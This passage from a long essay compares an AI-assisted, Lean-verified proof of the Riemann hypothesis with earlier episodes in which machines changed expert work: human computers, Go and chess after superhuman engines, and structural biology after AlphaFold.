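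All the checkers could conceivably share a flaw, although two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Few proofs have had better evidence behind them. In Tymoczko's terms this is still an experiment, but dozens of people repeated it within a day with different instruments. Claude resembles his Martian much more than the Illinois computer did, since it supplied ideas that its colleagues couldn't follow, but nobody had to accept the theorem on Claude's word.

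### What people have learned from it

Certainty about the Riemann hypothesis was useful in itself, because mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out that almost nobody doubted the hypothesis, which computers had confirmed for the first 12 trillion zeros. All the theorems that assumed only the results now proved no longer need the "if", and people can use them without understanding Alpöge's proof. One is Gary Miller's 1976 result that a certain fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake.

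Pagel thinks the code probably contains new links between areas of mathematics, and that these would be the more valuable result, but says nobody yet knows where they are. Hadari and Koberda (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. After the certification, mathematicians could explain why they accepted the theorem, but not yet why the argument works, which of its ideas matter, or where else those ideas might lead.

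On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The best digested was a readable proof that the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. The second was Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's proof of the same result for Navier–Stokes, which settles the case that OpenAI's September proof had left open. Its strategy was clear, but the paper still needed to be written up properly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last, although Tao noted that it at least had a human author whom people could ask about it.

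Soon afterwards, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves exactly the same five theorems, and six proof checkers accepted it. Sernau's group also made an edition for readers, which is about four times as long because a text that is easy to follow has to spell more out.

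The human accounts are still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems, covers only the original zeta function. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists later efforts, including a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which identifies the steps it accepts without proving. Naskręcki's atlas links every step to the code, but Naskręcki has checked only some of those steps individually.

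Prose accounts of a Lean proof also need checking, because a valid Lean file doesn't show that they describe it correctly. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem doesn't correspond to the written proof. AI models drafted most of the guides to the Riemann proof, so those guides could also fail to match the Lean code.

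Within ten days the company Axiom extended the method to families of larger number systems, assuming three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized in Lean. This shows that the method works beyond the original number systems, but it is weaker evidence of human understanding, because a company with strong models can extend a proof that no person has mastered. McBurnett reports that Kevin Buzzard said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

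### The old steps in a new order

After the four-colour theorem was proved in 1976, mathematicians took about twenty years to find a simpler proof and nearly thirty to produce a formal one. By then most had long accepted the theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first, acceptance followed in a day, and a much shorter version followed in five days. In the 1970s people were uneasy about whether the four-colour theorem was really proved. Few ask that about the Riemann hypothesis, and the unease now is about what the proof is.

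Appel and Haken could always have answered that question. Their strategy fits into a few paragraphs, and the part that nobody read applies the same procedure 1,834 times. Someone who had worked through ten of these applications would have learned little from the rest. But the unread part of the Riemann proof may contain ideas that nobody has noticed. Alpöge chose the starting point and knows the general plan, but people still have to discover much of the argument.

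This may turn out to be an advantage. A proof by cases can resist simplification for decades, as the four-colour theorem did, because there is no further idea to find. Alpöge expects his proof to become far simpler. The shortened version is already about as long as Gonthier's formal proof, although it relies on a much bigger library and the two languages aren't directly comparable. Length is no longer the main obstacle, as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also shows. Specialists had understood the argument for thirty years, yet Anthropic needed 13 million lines to put it into Lean.

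### Testing Tao's talk rule

Appel and Haken could have given the expert-level talk that Tao would require before publication, and so could Hales in 1998. Alpöge could not have given such a talk on 20 November, because he had not mastered much of the mathematics in his proof and intended to learn it afterwards.

The rule would have done harm if it had kept the Lean files private until he had. The shorter proof, the guides and the extension all came from people who could download the files. Other number theorists would have kept working on a theorem that somebody had already proved, and rumours would have spread, as they did before the Navier–Stokes announcement. The rule would also have delayed the Jacobian counterexample, which anyone can check by hand, until somebody could explain it.

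The Riemann hypothesis is not a typical case, though. Dozens of volunteers spent their weekend on it because it was the most famous problem in mathematics. An author who posts an unexplained proof about a little-known class of groups can't expect the same help. For such results the rule makes sense as a condition for journal publication, and authors could still release the files earlier, with a date to establish priority.

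A good talk also doesn't guarantee a correct theorem. Kempe could have lectured well on his four-colour proof during the eleven years before Heawood found the mistake in it. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was written without AI. Another Stanford mathematician had already spent months on the manuscript. Torres reports that within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it. According to McBurnett, some ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The argument also depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Journals therefore have reason to ask for a formal check as well as a talk.

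The person giving the talk doesn't have to be an author. On 1 December Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge who had no part in the discovery, lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians, as described in Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. If journals accepted a talk from anyone who had learned a proof well enough, authors would have a reason to recruit such people and share the credit with them.

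## Human computers: a mathematical occupation that disappeared

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. Electronic machines then took over nearly all of this work in about twenty years. No other group in the history of mathematics has lost so much of its work to machines, so human computers are an obvious comparison for people who prove theorems today.

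David Alan Grier, who wrote the standard history of human computers, begins *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* (2001) with Halley's comet. In 1758, Alexis-Claude Clairaut and two friends, Joseph Lalande and Reine Lepaute, spent nearly five months in Paris calculating how Jupiter and Saturn would affect the date of the comet's return. Their predicted date was off by 31 days, and the mathematician Jean d'Alembert called the work "more laborious than deep", but other scientists soon set up computing groups.

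### Logarithms made like pins

Before calculators, people used tables of logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. They looked up the logarithms of two numbers, added them, and found the number whose logarithm was the total. In the 1790s the French revolutionaries made angles decimal along with other measures, so the old trigonometric tables no longer matched the new units. The government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony to produce new ones, along with logarithms of all the whole numbers up to 200,000.

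Prony didn't expect to live long enough to finish. Then, in a second-hand bookshop, he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour and decided to make logarithms the way factories made pins. Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an account he read to the French Academy of Sciences in 1824, describes three groups:

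- Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas.
- Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers, which they wrote along the top line of each sheet.
- Seventy or eighty people filled in the other 99 lines. They needed only to add, subtract and write legibly, and each did 900 to 1,000 sums a day.

The archives show a smaller and less efficient operation. Peaucelle (2012) finds in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* that eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators made the first version of the tables in about nine months. It had so many errors that Prony had everything recalculated, and the checking lasted two and a half years. By then he had lost his political support, and nobody published the full tables. In 1797 he dismissed 31 of his staff because of a government budget cut.

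### Filling in a table by addition

Someone who can only add can produce a table that seems to need multiplication, such as a table of the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on. The differences between neighbouring cubes are 7, 19, 37 and so on, the differences between those are 12, 18, 24 and so on, and the differences between those are always 6. With the cubes and each set of differences in side-by-side columns, a mathematician supplies the top line, which is 1, 7, 12, 6. The clerk copies the 6 down the last column and makes each remaining entry by adding the number directly above it to the number to the right of that one.

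| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 61 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 91 | 36 | 6 |

For example, the clerk gets 125 by adding 64 and 61, and doesn't need to know what a cube is. The differences between logarithms never become constant as those between cubes do, but over a short stretch they are close enough to constant for the method to work. Prony's mathematicians therefore had to supply new starting numbers at regular intervals.

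The method's weakness is that mistakes spread. If the clerk writes 25 instead of 24 in the third line, the cube of 5 comes out 1 too high, the cube of 6 is 3 too high, and the cube of 7 is 6 too high.

Differences also help to find mistakes in a finished table. Suppose someone has copied 64 as 65 in a list of the first seven cubes. The third differences are then 7, 3, 9 and 5 instead of all being 6. Gertrude Blanch, who ran the largest computing group of the 1930s, relied on this check because having two people do the same sum wasn't enough. According to *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, Grier's article for the Mathematical Association of America, she learned that people who use the same method tend to make the same mistakes.

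Prony noticed that his least intelligent workers made the fewest errors. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do their work. He claimed that his Difference Engine would have cut Prony's workforce from 96 to 12, but he never finished a full version.

### Who the computers were

Some computers were close to being scientists. The American *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for navigators, employed Maria Mitchell, who later became the first professor of astronomy at Vassar College. At the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, most computers were boys aged 13 to 20. Many soon left, but Edwin Dunkin, who started in 1838 at 17, working twelve-hour days, eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

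The Harvard Observatory began hiring women as computers in 1876, and women gradually came to do much of the computing elsewhere too. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, argues that employers chose them chiefly because they were cheap. Even women with degrees earned much less than men.

The Mathematical Tables Project began in New York in 1938 as a work scheme for the unemployed. By 1940 it had a staff of 450 and was the largest computing organization in the world, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The rules required it to use methods that needed as many people as possible. Grier told Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) that most of the workers didn't understand division, so the project had separate groups for adding, subtracting and multiplying, and a tiny one for long division.

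Their supervisors were mathematicians with advanced degrees whom nobody else would hire, many because they were women, Jewish, Black or disabled. Blanch had a doctorate from Cornell and had been keeping the books for a hat shop. No successful mathematician would risk his reputation by leading the project. One member of the National Academy of Sciences argued that mathematicians are successful people and the poor are not, so the poor can't be scientists. He wanted the government to spend the money on about 30 students instead.

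*West Area Computers* records that the number of women computers at Langley, an aircraft research laboratory in Virginia, grew from five in 1935 to about 400 in 1946. Women started at $1,440 a year with "subprofessional" status, while equally skilled men started at $2,600 as professionals. Black women worked in a segregated unit, the West Area Computers. Yet the pay was better than most women could get elsewhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) reports that the computers earned more than secretaries and that most were college graduates. One computer had previously earned $550 a year as a teacher, according to NASA.

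The atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos recruited scientists' wives to do its early calculations, which The New Atlantis calls the most famous modern example of human computing. By 1945, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had more than 100 women calculating the paths of shells.

### Machines that created jobs, and machines that ended them

Reliable mechanical calculators were common in offices by the 1910s, and Daston thinks they may at first have increased the number of people who calculated. Each machine needed an operator to enter the numbers and somebody to plan the work. At the British *Nautical Almanac*, a supervisor used to tell one man to "do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished tables four or five months later. After Leslie Comrie introduced machines around 1930, six or seven people shared the job and needed more than 100 sets of instructions. Planning took up 20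 to 30 per cent of the work.

Costs still fell by at least a fifth because Comrie replaced well-paid computers, many of whom had worked at home, with young unmarried women in an office. Machines allowed less experienced people to do the calculations, so some computers lost their work decades before a machine could do the whole job.

An electronic computer could follow a long list of instructions without an operator at each step. Someone still had to write the instructions, and experienced human computers already knew how to break a calculation into small steps. The Ballistic Research Laboratory chose six women from its staff to program ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, as *Historical Context* describes. At Langley, Vera Huckel, one of the first women computers there, wrote the program for the laboratory's first electronic machine.

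Others operated the new machines or checked programs by redoing the sums by hand. Blanch went to an Air Force laboratory, where she studied the mathematics of supersonic flight. Former members of her project edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which sold extremely well for decades.

These careers are well known because they were successful, so they are a poor guide to what happened to everyone else. Twelve mathematicians had directed the 450 people on the Tables Project, some of whom had learned only to add and were not obvious candidates for programming. Many computers also lost their jobs when the war ended, since most of the wartime groups broke up before electronic machines could replace them.

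After that, the change was quick. IBM began selling its 701 computer in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all large calculations, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Langley closed the West Area unit on 5 May 1958, when a woman who had joined Langley at 21 in 1942 would have been about 37. The closure memo, Thompson (1958), *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson*, lists new posts for the women who still worked in the unit, so they kept their employer.

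### Do mathematicians always stay ahead of the machine?

Research mathematicians came through all this very well. Jordan Ellenberg's remark about reclassifying mathematics as computation comes from an optimistic passage in his book *How Not to Be Wrong*. In the passage, which Understanding AI quotes, he adds that computers haven't put mathematicians out of work. He says mathematicians have stayed just ahead of the machines, "like action heroes outracing a fireball", and would do the same if machines took over today's research, unless the machines completely surpassed people's mental powers and ended civilization.

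Mathematicians gained from cheaper calculation because they used it in their work and few were paid to supply it. Electronic computers let Appel and Haken test their 1,834 configurations, and let others confirm the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproven, for trillions of zeros. Human computers were paid to supply numbers, and once machines could do that for less, their employers had no other reason to keep them.

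Ellenberg's "we" therefore leaves out people whose work became computation. If such people stop counting as mathematicians, then mathematicians stay ahead of the machine by definition. But Mitchell and Blanch were mathematicians by any standard, and much of their paid work now counts as computation.

Reclassifying work also lowers the standing of the people who still do it. Around 1800, people saw brilliant mental arithmetic as an early sign of mathematical genius, as with Carl Friedrich Gauss, but by the end of the century it was a music-hall act. Daston finds that calculating machines made human calculators seem mechanical, rather than making machines seem intelligent. Guo's proposal to give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce would apply the same judgement to proofs.

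Mathematicians could also give up calculation easily because many already thought of it as the lesser part of their work, as d'Alembert's remark suggests. By 1950 universities chose professors for their theorems, as they still do, and not for their arithmetic.

### Which group do theorem-provers resemble?

How closely mathematicians resemble the human computers depends on what they need a proof for. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex. He told Understanding AI that he starts with a picture of the whole project and the methods he wants, then has the model read certain papers and fill in the details. He uses proofs as parts of a larger project, so he benefits when they become easier to produce, as mathematicians did when arithmetic became easier. Another student might spend three years proving one of those details as a thesis. Because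 the proof is that student's finished product, their position is much closer to that of the human computers.

Most research mathematicians use other people's lemmas and are judged by their own theorems. Someone with a permanent post can move towards work that uses other people's lemmas, but someone applying for a job still has to show a committee their own theorems.

The most successful human computers moved up into the middle group of Prony's pyramid, where people broke mathematical problems into steps for others to follow. Early electronic machines required many people to do this work. Today's models do much of it, as Claude did once Alpöge had chosen a direction for the Riemann proof. Choosing a direction is the kind of work Prony's top group of four or five people did.

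In the early 1950s, people could still earn a living by recalculating a program's results by hand, but that work disappeared as machines became more reliable. Mathematicians do similar work when they check that a Lean statement matches its accompanying paper, and it may not last much longer either.

The comparison is weakest on what people want from the result. A navigator with an accurate table had no reason to ask how someone had calculated it, but mathematicians with a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still want to know why it is true. Universities also pay mathematicians largely to teach, so a machine that proves theorems wouldn't replace all their paid work, whereas the electronic computer did replace all the work that Langley paid its human computers to do.

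## Go and chess after machines beat the champions

Machines now play chess and Go far better than any person, yet both games still have professional players. People who are optimistic about mathematics often mention this. The games also provide the best evidence on whether experts improve when they can learn from a program stronger than any of them.

### How far ahead the machines are

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match by calculating 200 million positions a second. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that by the early 2000s top players said they could no longer beat the best programs running on an ordinary PC.

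Machines took longer to beat the champions at Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 choices at each move and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes far too many possibilities for Deep Blue's kind of search. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains how the company DeepMind narrowed the search. One neural network, trained on about 30 million moves by strong human players, suggested moves worth considering. Another estimated who was winning, so the program didn't have to follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game.

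In March 2016 AlphaGo beat South Korea's Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators, and its own network estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. A year later AlphaGo beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes Ke's verdict that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, a new version that had learned only by playing against itself won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke.

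Elo ratings measure players' strength and predict how often one player will beat another. No person has passed 3,900 at Go, while the self-taught AlphaGo reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. If the two figures are comparable, a person rated 3,900 would beat AlphaGo in about one game in 1,600.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, played three games against KataGo, a free program that most professionals study with. He began each game with two stones already on the board. In Lantz's interview *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says this handicap is worth about 18 points, and that a similar program wins roughly 90 per cent of its casual games against professionals on those terms. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. KataGo had only 20 seconds a move while Shin had five hours, and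 Morse thinks the organizers had turned down its settings for handicap games. Shin's result was still remarkable, but it does not show that people are catching up.

### Prize money, audiences and recruitment

The best players still earn a lot. Shin's prize money exceeded a billion won (about $750,000) in each of the four years to 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics* (2023). Beating KataGo earned him another 250 million won and a luxury car, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Morse heard that two rich Korean fans had paid for the match.

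Tournament prizes have done less well. The winner of the 2026 LG Cup, a major international Go tournament, received 300 million won and the runner-up 100 million, according to Star News Korea (2026). The winner's prize was the same in 2016, so inflation has cut its value by roughly a fifth. The prize fund for the world chess championship match was $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024. These figures show no boom in prize money, but sponsors come and go for many reasons, so they don't show that machines drove sponsors away.

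Chess gained a huge audience, though mostly more than twenty years after Deep Blue. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, after the pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Programs made the game easier to watch, because a bar beside the board now shows beginners who is winning. Some Go broadcasts have copied the idea.

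The evidence on Go's popularity is mixed. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, says Go became even more popular in Korea after his defeat, but he was writing on the website of Google, which owns DeepMind. Myongji University, near Seoul, decided in 2024 to close the Go studies department it had opened in 1997. Korea has fewer and fewer children, so AI may have had little to do with the closure.

Professional Go has continued. *Opening strategies* draws on 31,559 games that 1,852 people played between 2016 and 2024. But playing in tournaments doesn't guarantee a living. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *The dual edges of AI* that leading professionals earn more than $100,000 in prize money. Players below that level depend more on teaching, so they are the most exposed to a free program that can answer a student's questions at any hour. Reliable figures on how their income has changed are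 hard to find.

### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one again, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been the only reason.

"I learned Go as an art", Lee says in a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article, quoted by the user towforce in smatovic's chess forum thread *Article* (2026). He thinks copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. Lee now teaches at UNIST, a Korean science university. In August he said he had lost his job to AI, but told others not to panic, according to *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수* (연, 2026).

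Unlike the human computers, Lee could still have earned money by playing in tournaments. He stopped because what he had worked for since childhood no longer meant the same to him. Counts of jobs and prize money don't measure this kind of loss. Noga Alon's decision to stop trying Erdős problems is similar, although Alon still has a post and other mathematics to do.

### Seventy-one years of Go moves

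Human play got better after 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo choose the best move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human one. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance and the player's gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97 (100 minus 3).

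The average score barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and strong programs became public in 2017.

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. These moves began to come earlier in the game and became much better. Before AI, they were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves by the same players at the same stage. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the difference almost disappeared.

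Perhaps players had simply memorized the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, so a player can't have memorized the answer. These moves had also improved.
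- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, and found the same improvement.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record. Human players still departed from known sequences earlier than before.

Memorization therefore can't explain the whole improvement. A before-and-after comparison alone can't prove that AI caused it, but Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment. Korean professionals doing military service had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while those outside the army did.

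Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found steady improvement over four decades, with no jump like the one in Go. Only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, and the neural-network programs of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players. A likely reason is that chess programs improved gradually, while Go players went from having no program worth learning from to a superhuman one in about a year.

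### Who gained most, and did everyone start playing alike?

Young players seem to have gained most. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which younger Go professionals improved considerably more than older ones. In chess, the record for the youngest grandmaster, the game's highest title, fell by only two months between 1958 and 1991, from 15 years and 6 months to 15 years and 4 months. By 2002 it had fallen to 12 years and 7 months. The internet arrived at the same time as strong programs, so both probably helped.

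Access to computers also mattered. In the 1980s, West German chess players could buy chess computers and Soviet players mostly couldn't, and the West Germans improved more. Magnus Carlsen became world champion despite coming from Norway, a country with little chess tradition. In Go, Fanatical Futurist (2026) mentions Choi Jeong, who in 2022 became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament.

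But easier access hasn't made players more equal at the top. In a lecture marking ten years since his match, Lee said AI had widened the gap because the best players use it better, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). Choi and colleagues have evidence that partly supports this. They examined standard corner openings, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner of the board. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. The program's moves come without explanations, and Choi and colleagues argue that only a very strong player can work out the reasons for them. Their figures show who adopted the new patterns but don't measure whose results improved most.

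The same study shows that openings have become more alike. For about fifteen years, the four most popular patterns had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total. After the first strong public program appeared in February 2017, the share of the top four rose to 37 per cent. The most popular new pattern, which had almost never appeared before, soon made up 18.7 per cent.

This is consistent with the finding that play became more novel, because Shin and colleagues compared each game with past games, while Choi and colleagues compared games played in the same year. Players abandoned the old patterns and moved to the same few new ones. Two games can also share a pattern in one corner and differ everywhere else. Professionals now spend less time on the opening and more on the later stages, where preparation can't help them.

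Mathematicians who learn from the same few models could similarly converge on the same methods. Such convergence does little harm in Go as long as the favoured moves are good, but mathematicians often find new theorems by proving a known one in a different way.

### Learning from a program

For centuries a serious Go student had to find a master and usually live in East Asia. Morse, who teaches in the United States, now tests his own theories on the Go program KataGo. He predicts that a change will gain half a point, finds that it loses three, and tries to work out why. In *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, 정 (2026) considers this new way of studying to be a bigger change than any change of champion. A mathematics student can go further than Morse, because AI models can explain their answers in words.

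Some of this study is memorization. In the second game of his match, Shin steered KataGo into one of the most complicated corner sequences in Go and played it perfectly because he had already learned the correct moves from KataGo. Morse thinks such cases are now less common in Go, where professionals concentrate on general principles of the opening. Chess grandmasters still memorize long sequences prepared with programs. Carlsen and others have promoted a version of chess that shuffles the pieces at the start, which makes this preparation useless.

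Morse sees the worst effects among weaker players. When he was learning, he would lose a game, guess where he had gone wrong and try something else next time. Beginners now look up the right move first and never form a question of their own. He says the most toxic way to view Go is as an "answer sheet".

The programs also made cheating easy. Morse says it is very common in online Go. In 2020 the Korean Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using AI in an online game. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted having cheated online when he was younger but denied cheating at the board, and nobody has proved that he did. Even unproven suspicion does damage when spectators pay to see what a person can do unaided.

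### What spectators pay for

In *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, Dahlgren (2026) argues for a hopeful view of the future of mathematics, in which AI would solve the hardest problems, people would concentrate on digesting the proofs, and the subject would attract new attention, as chess did after Deep Blue. Dahlgren also expects machine proofs to remain understandable, because most moves by the best chess program look normal to experts. The Jacobian counterexample fits this prediction fairly well, but the 17-million-line Riemann proof does not.

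A more basic problem with the comparison is that spectators pay to watch people compete, while someone who needs a theorem can use it whoever found it. A better machine doesn't replace what spectators pay for, just as cars didn't end running races. Players can also always start a new game, but a theorem can be proved for the first time only once, so each problem a machine solves leaves one fewer for people who want priority.

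Go players also had a strong reason to learn from the machine, because they had to play without it. Mathematicians can use the model while they work. The improvement that Shin and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to mathematics unless universities sometimes test what people can do alone, for example in oral examinations or at a blackboard.

Still, mathematics is partly a human performance. The Fields Medal has an age limit, as some sports competitions do, and mathematicians admire Perelman's proof partly because he worked on it alone for years. Dahlgren quotes Tim Gowers's warning that "the thrill of having your name forever associated with a particular theorem" may soon be over. If people value the achievement as well as the result, some will still care who can prove hard theorems unaided.

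Performance alone could perhaps pay for a few mathematical stars, but not for the thousands of people who now hold university posts. Millions of people can enjoy a chess game with the help of an on-screen bar that shows who is ahead, but only a few specialists can follow a research proof, and they don't pay to do so. Even chess, with its enormous audience, supports only a small number of people through prizes.

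Mathematicians could organize a contest of their own. First Proof has shown how to collect research questions with unpublished answers, and its organizers could give such questions to people in a room without computers. A hiring committee would learn a good deal from the results, but the winner would have proved something that the person who set the question already knew.

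## Protein science after AlphaFold

Biologists and drug designers need to know the shapes of proteins, whereas nobody needs the result of a Go game for further work. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes, which structural biologists had spent months or years finding by experiment. Structural biologists have had more than five years to adjust, while mathematicians have had less than one year to adjust to AI that solves famous problems.

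### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, or structure, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Scientists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, and databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences. The structure prediction problem is to work out the shape from the sequence alone.

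A protein has too many possible shapes to test them all. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) repeat a calculation by the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal, who estimated that a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Testing 10^13 of them a second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

People therefore found structures by experiment. The most common method, X-ray crystallography, has four main steps:

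1. Put the protein's gene into cells that will make the protein, and purify enough of it.
2. Grow the protein into a crystal, in which the copies line up in a regular pattern. Some proteins never form one.
3. Fire X-rays through the crystal and record the pattern of spots they make.
4. Work back from the spots to the positions of the atoms. The spots give the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, meaning where its peaks fall, and the calculation needs both.

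John Kendrew's pioneering protein structure took more than two decades to solve, according to Harvard Medicine (2024). Later structures took months or years and often cost $100,000 or more, and solving one could be enough for a doctorate.

Automation had made much of this work routine before AI. In molecular replacement, researchers use the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess to recover the missing phases, and software has made this fast since the early 2000s. From 2000 to 2017 the American Protein Structure Initiative ran the laboratory steps on a large scale. Even so, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that fewer than 3 per cent of the initiative's targets led to published structures, at roughly $66,000 to $138,000 each. By 2020 fewer than one known protein in a thousand had an experimental structure.

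### The 2020 contest

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked research groups to predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. To score a prediction, the organizers lay it over the experimental structure and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages, so 70, 92, 98 and 100 would give a score of 90. The assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

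Until 2016 the winners' average rarely passed 40. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

AlphaFold 2 compares related proteins from many species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together during evolution, so these paired changes are clues to its shape. The system learned to use these clues by training on structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals require experimenters to deposit their results.

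In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and about 365,000 predicted protein structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later its free database held more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

### Did people stop doing experiments?

The economists Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. The rate of deposits and the number of structures published in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* barely changed after July 2021. More than 60 per cent of the last deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so experimenters weren't just finishing old projects. But a steady count doesn't prove that the experiments were still worth their cost. Hill and Stein point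 out that experts with permanent posts may simply prefer to continue the work they trained for.

Experimenters changed how they worked once AlphaFold gave them a first guess at the structure of proteins that didn't resemble any solved one. Before its release, molecular replacement, which starts from such a guess, was about 40 percentage points less common for these proteins than for others, but by early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. More than half of the structures in this group with a reported starting model used one from AlphaFold. The gap began to close only when the predictions appeared, which is good evidence that AlphaFold was the cause.

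Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 deposited 45 to 49 per cent more structures than a baseline group of structural biologists. To separate AlphaFold's effect from the general advantage of using new methods, they looked at researchers who had adopted other leading developments in the field, and found smaller increases. They also matched researchers by their earlier careers. These comparisons can't rule out that the best-equipped laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish strict causal links. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind.

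AlphaFold could have greatly increased the number of structures its users deposit while the total stayed roughly steady. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold. If the laboratories behind those papers would have deposited a third fewer without AlphaFold, it raised the total by only about 7 per cent, which would be easy to miss.

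### New proteins or familiar ones?

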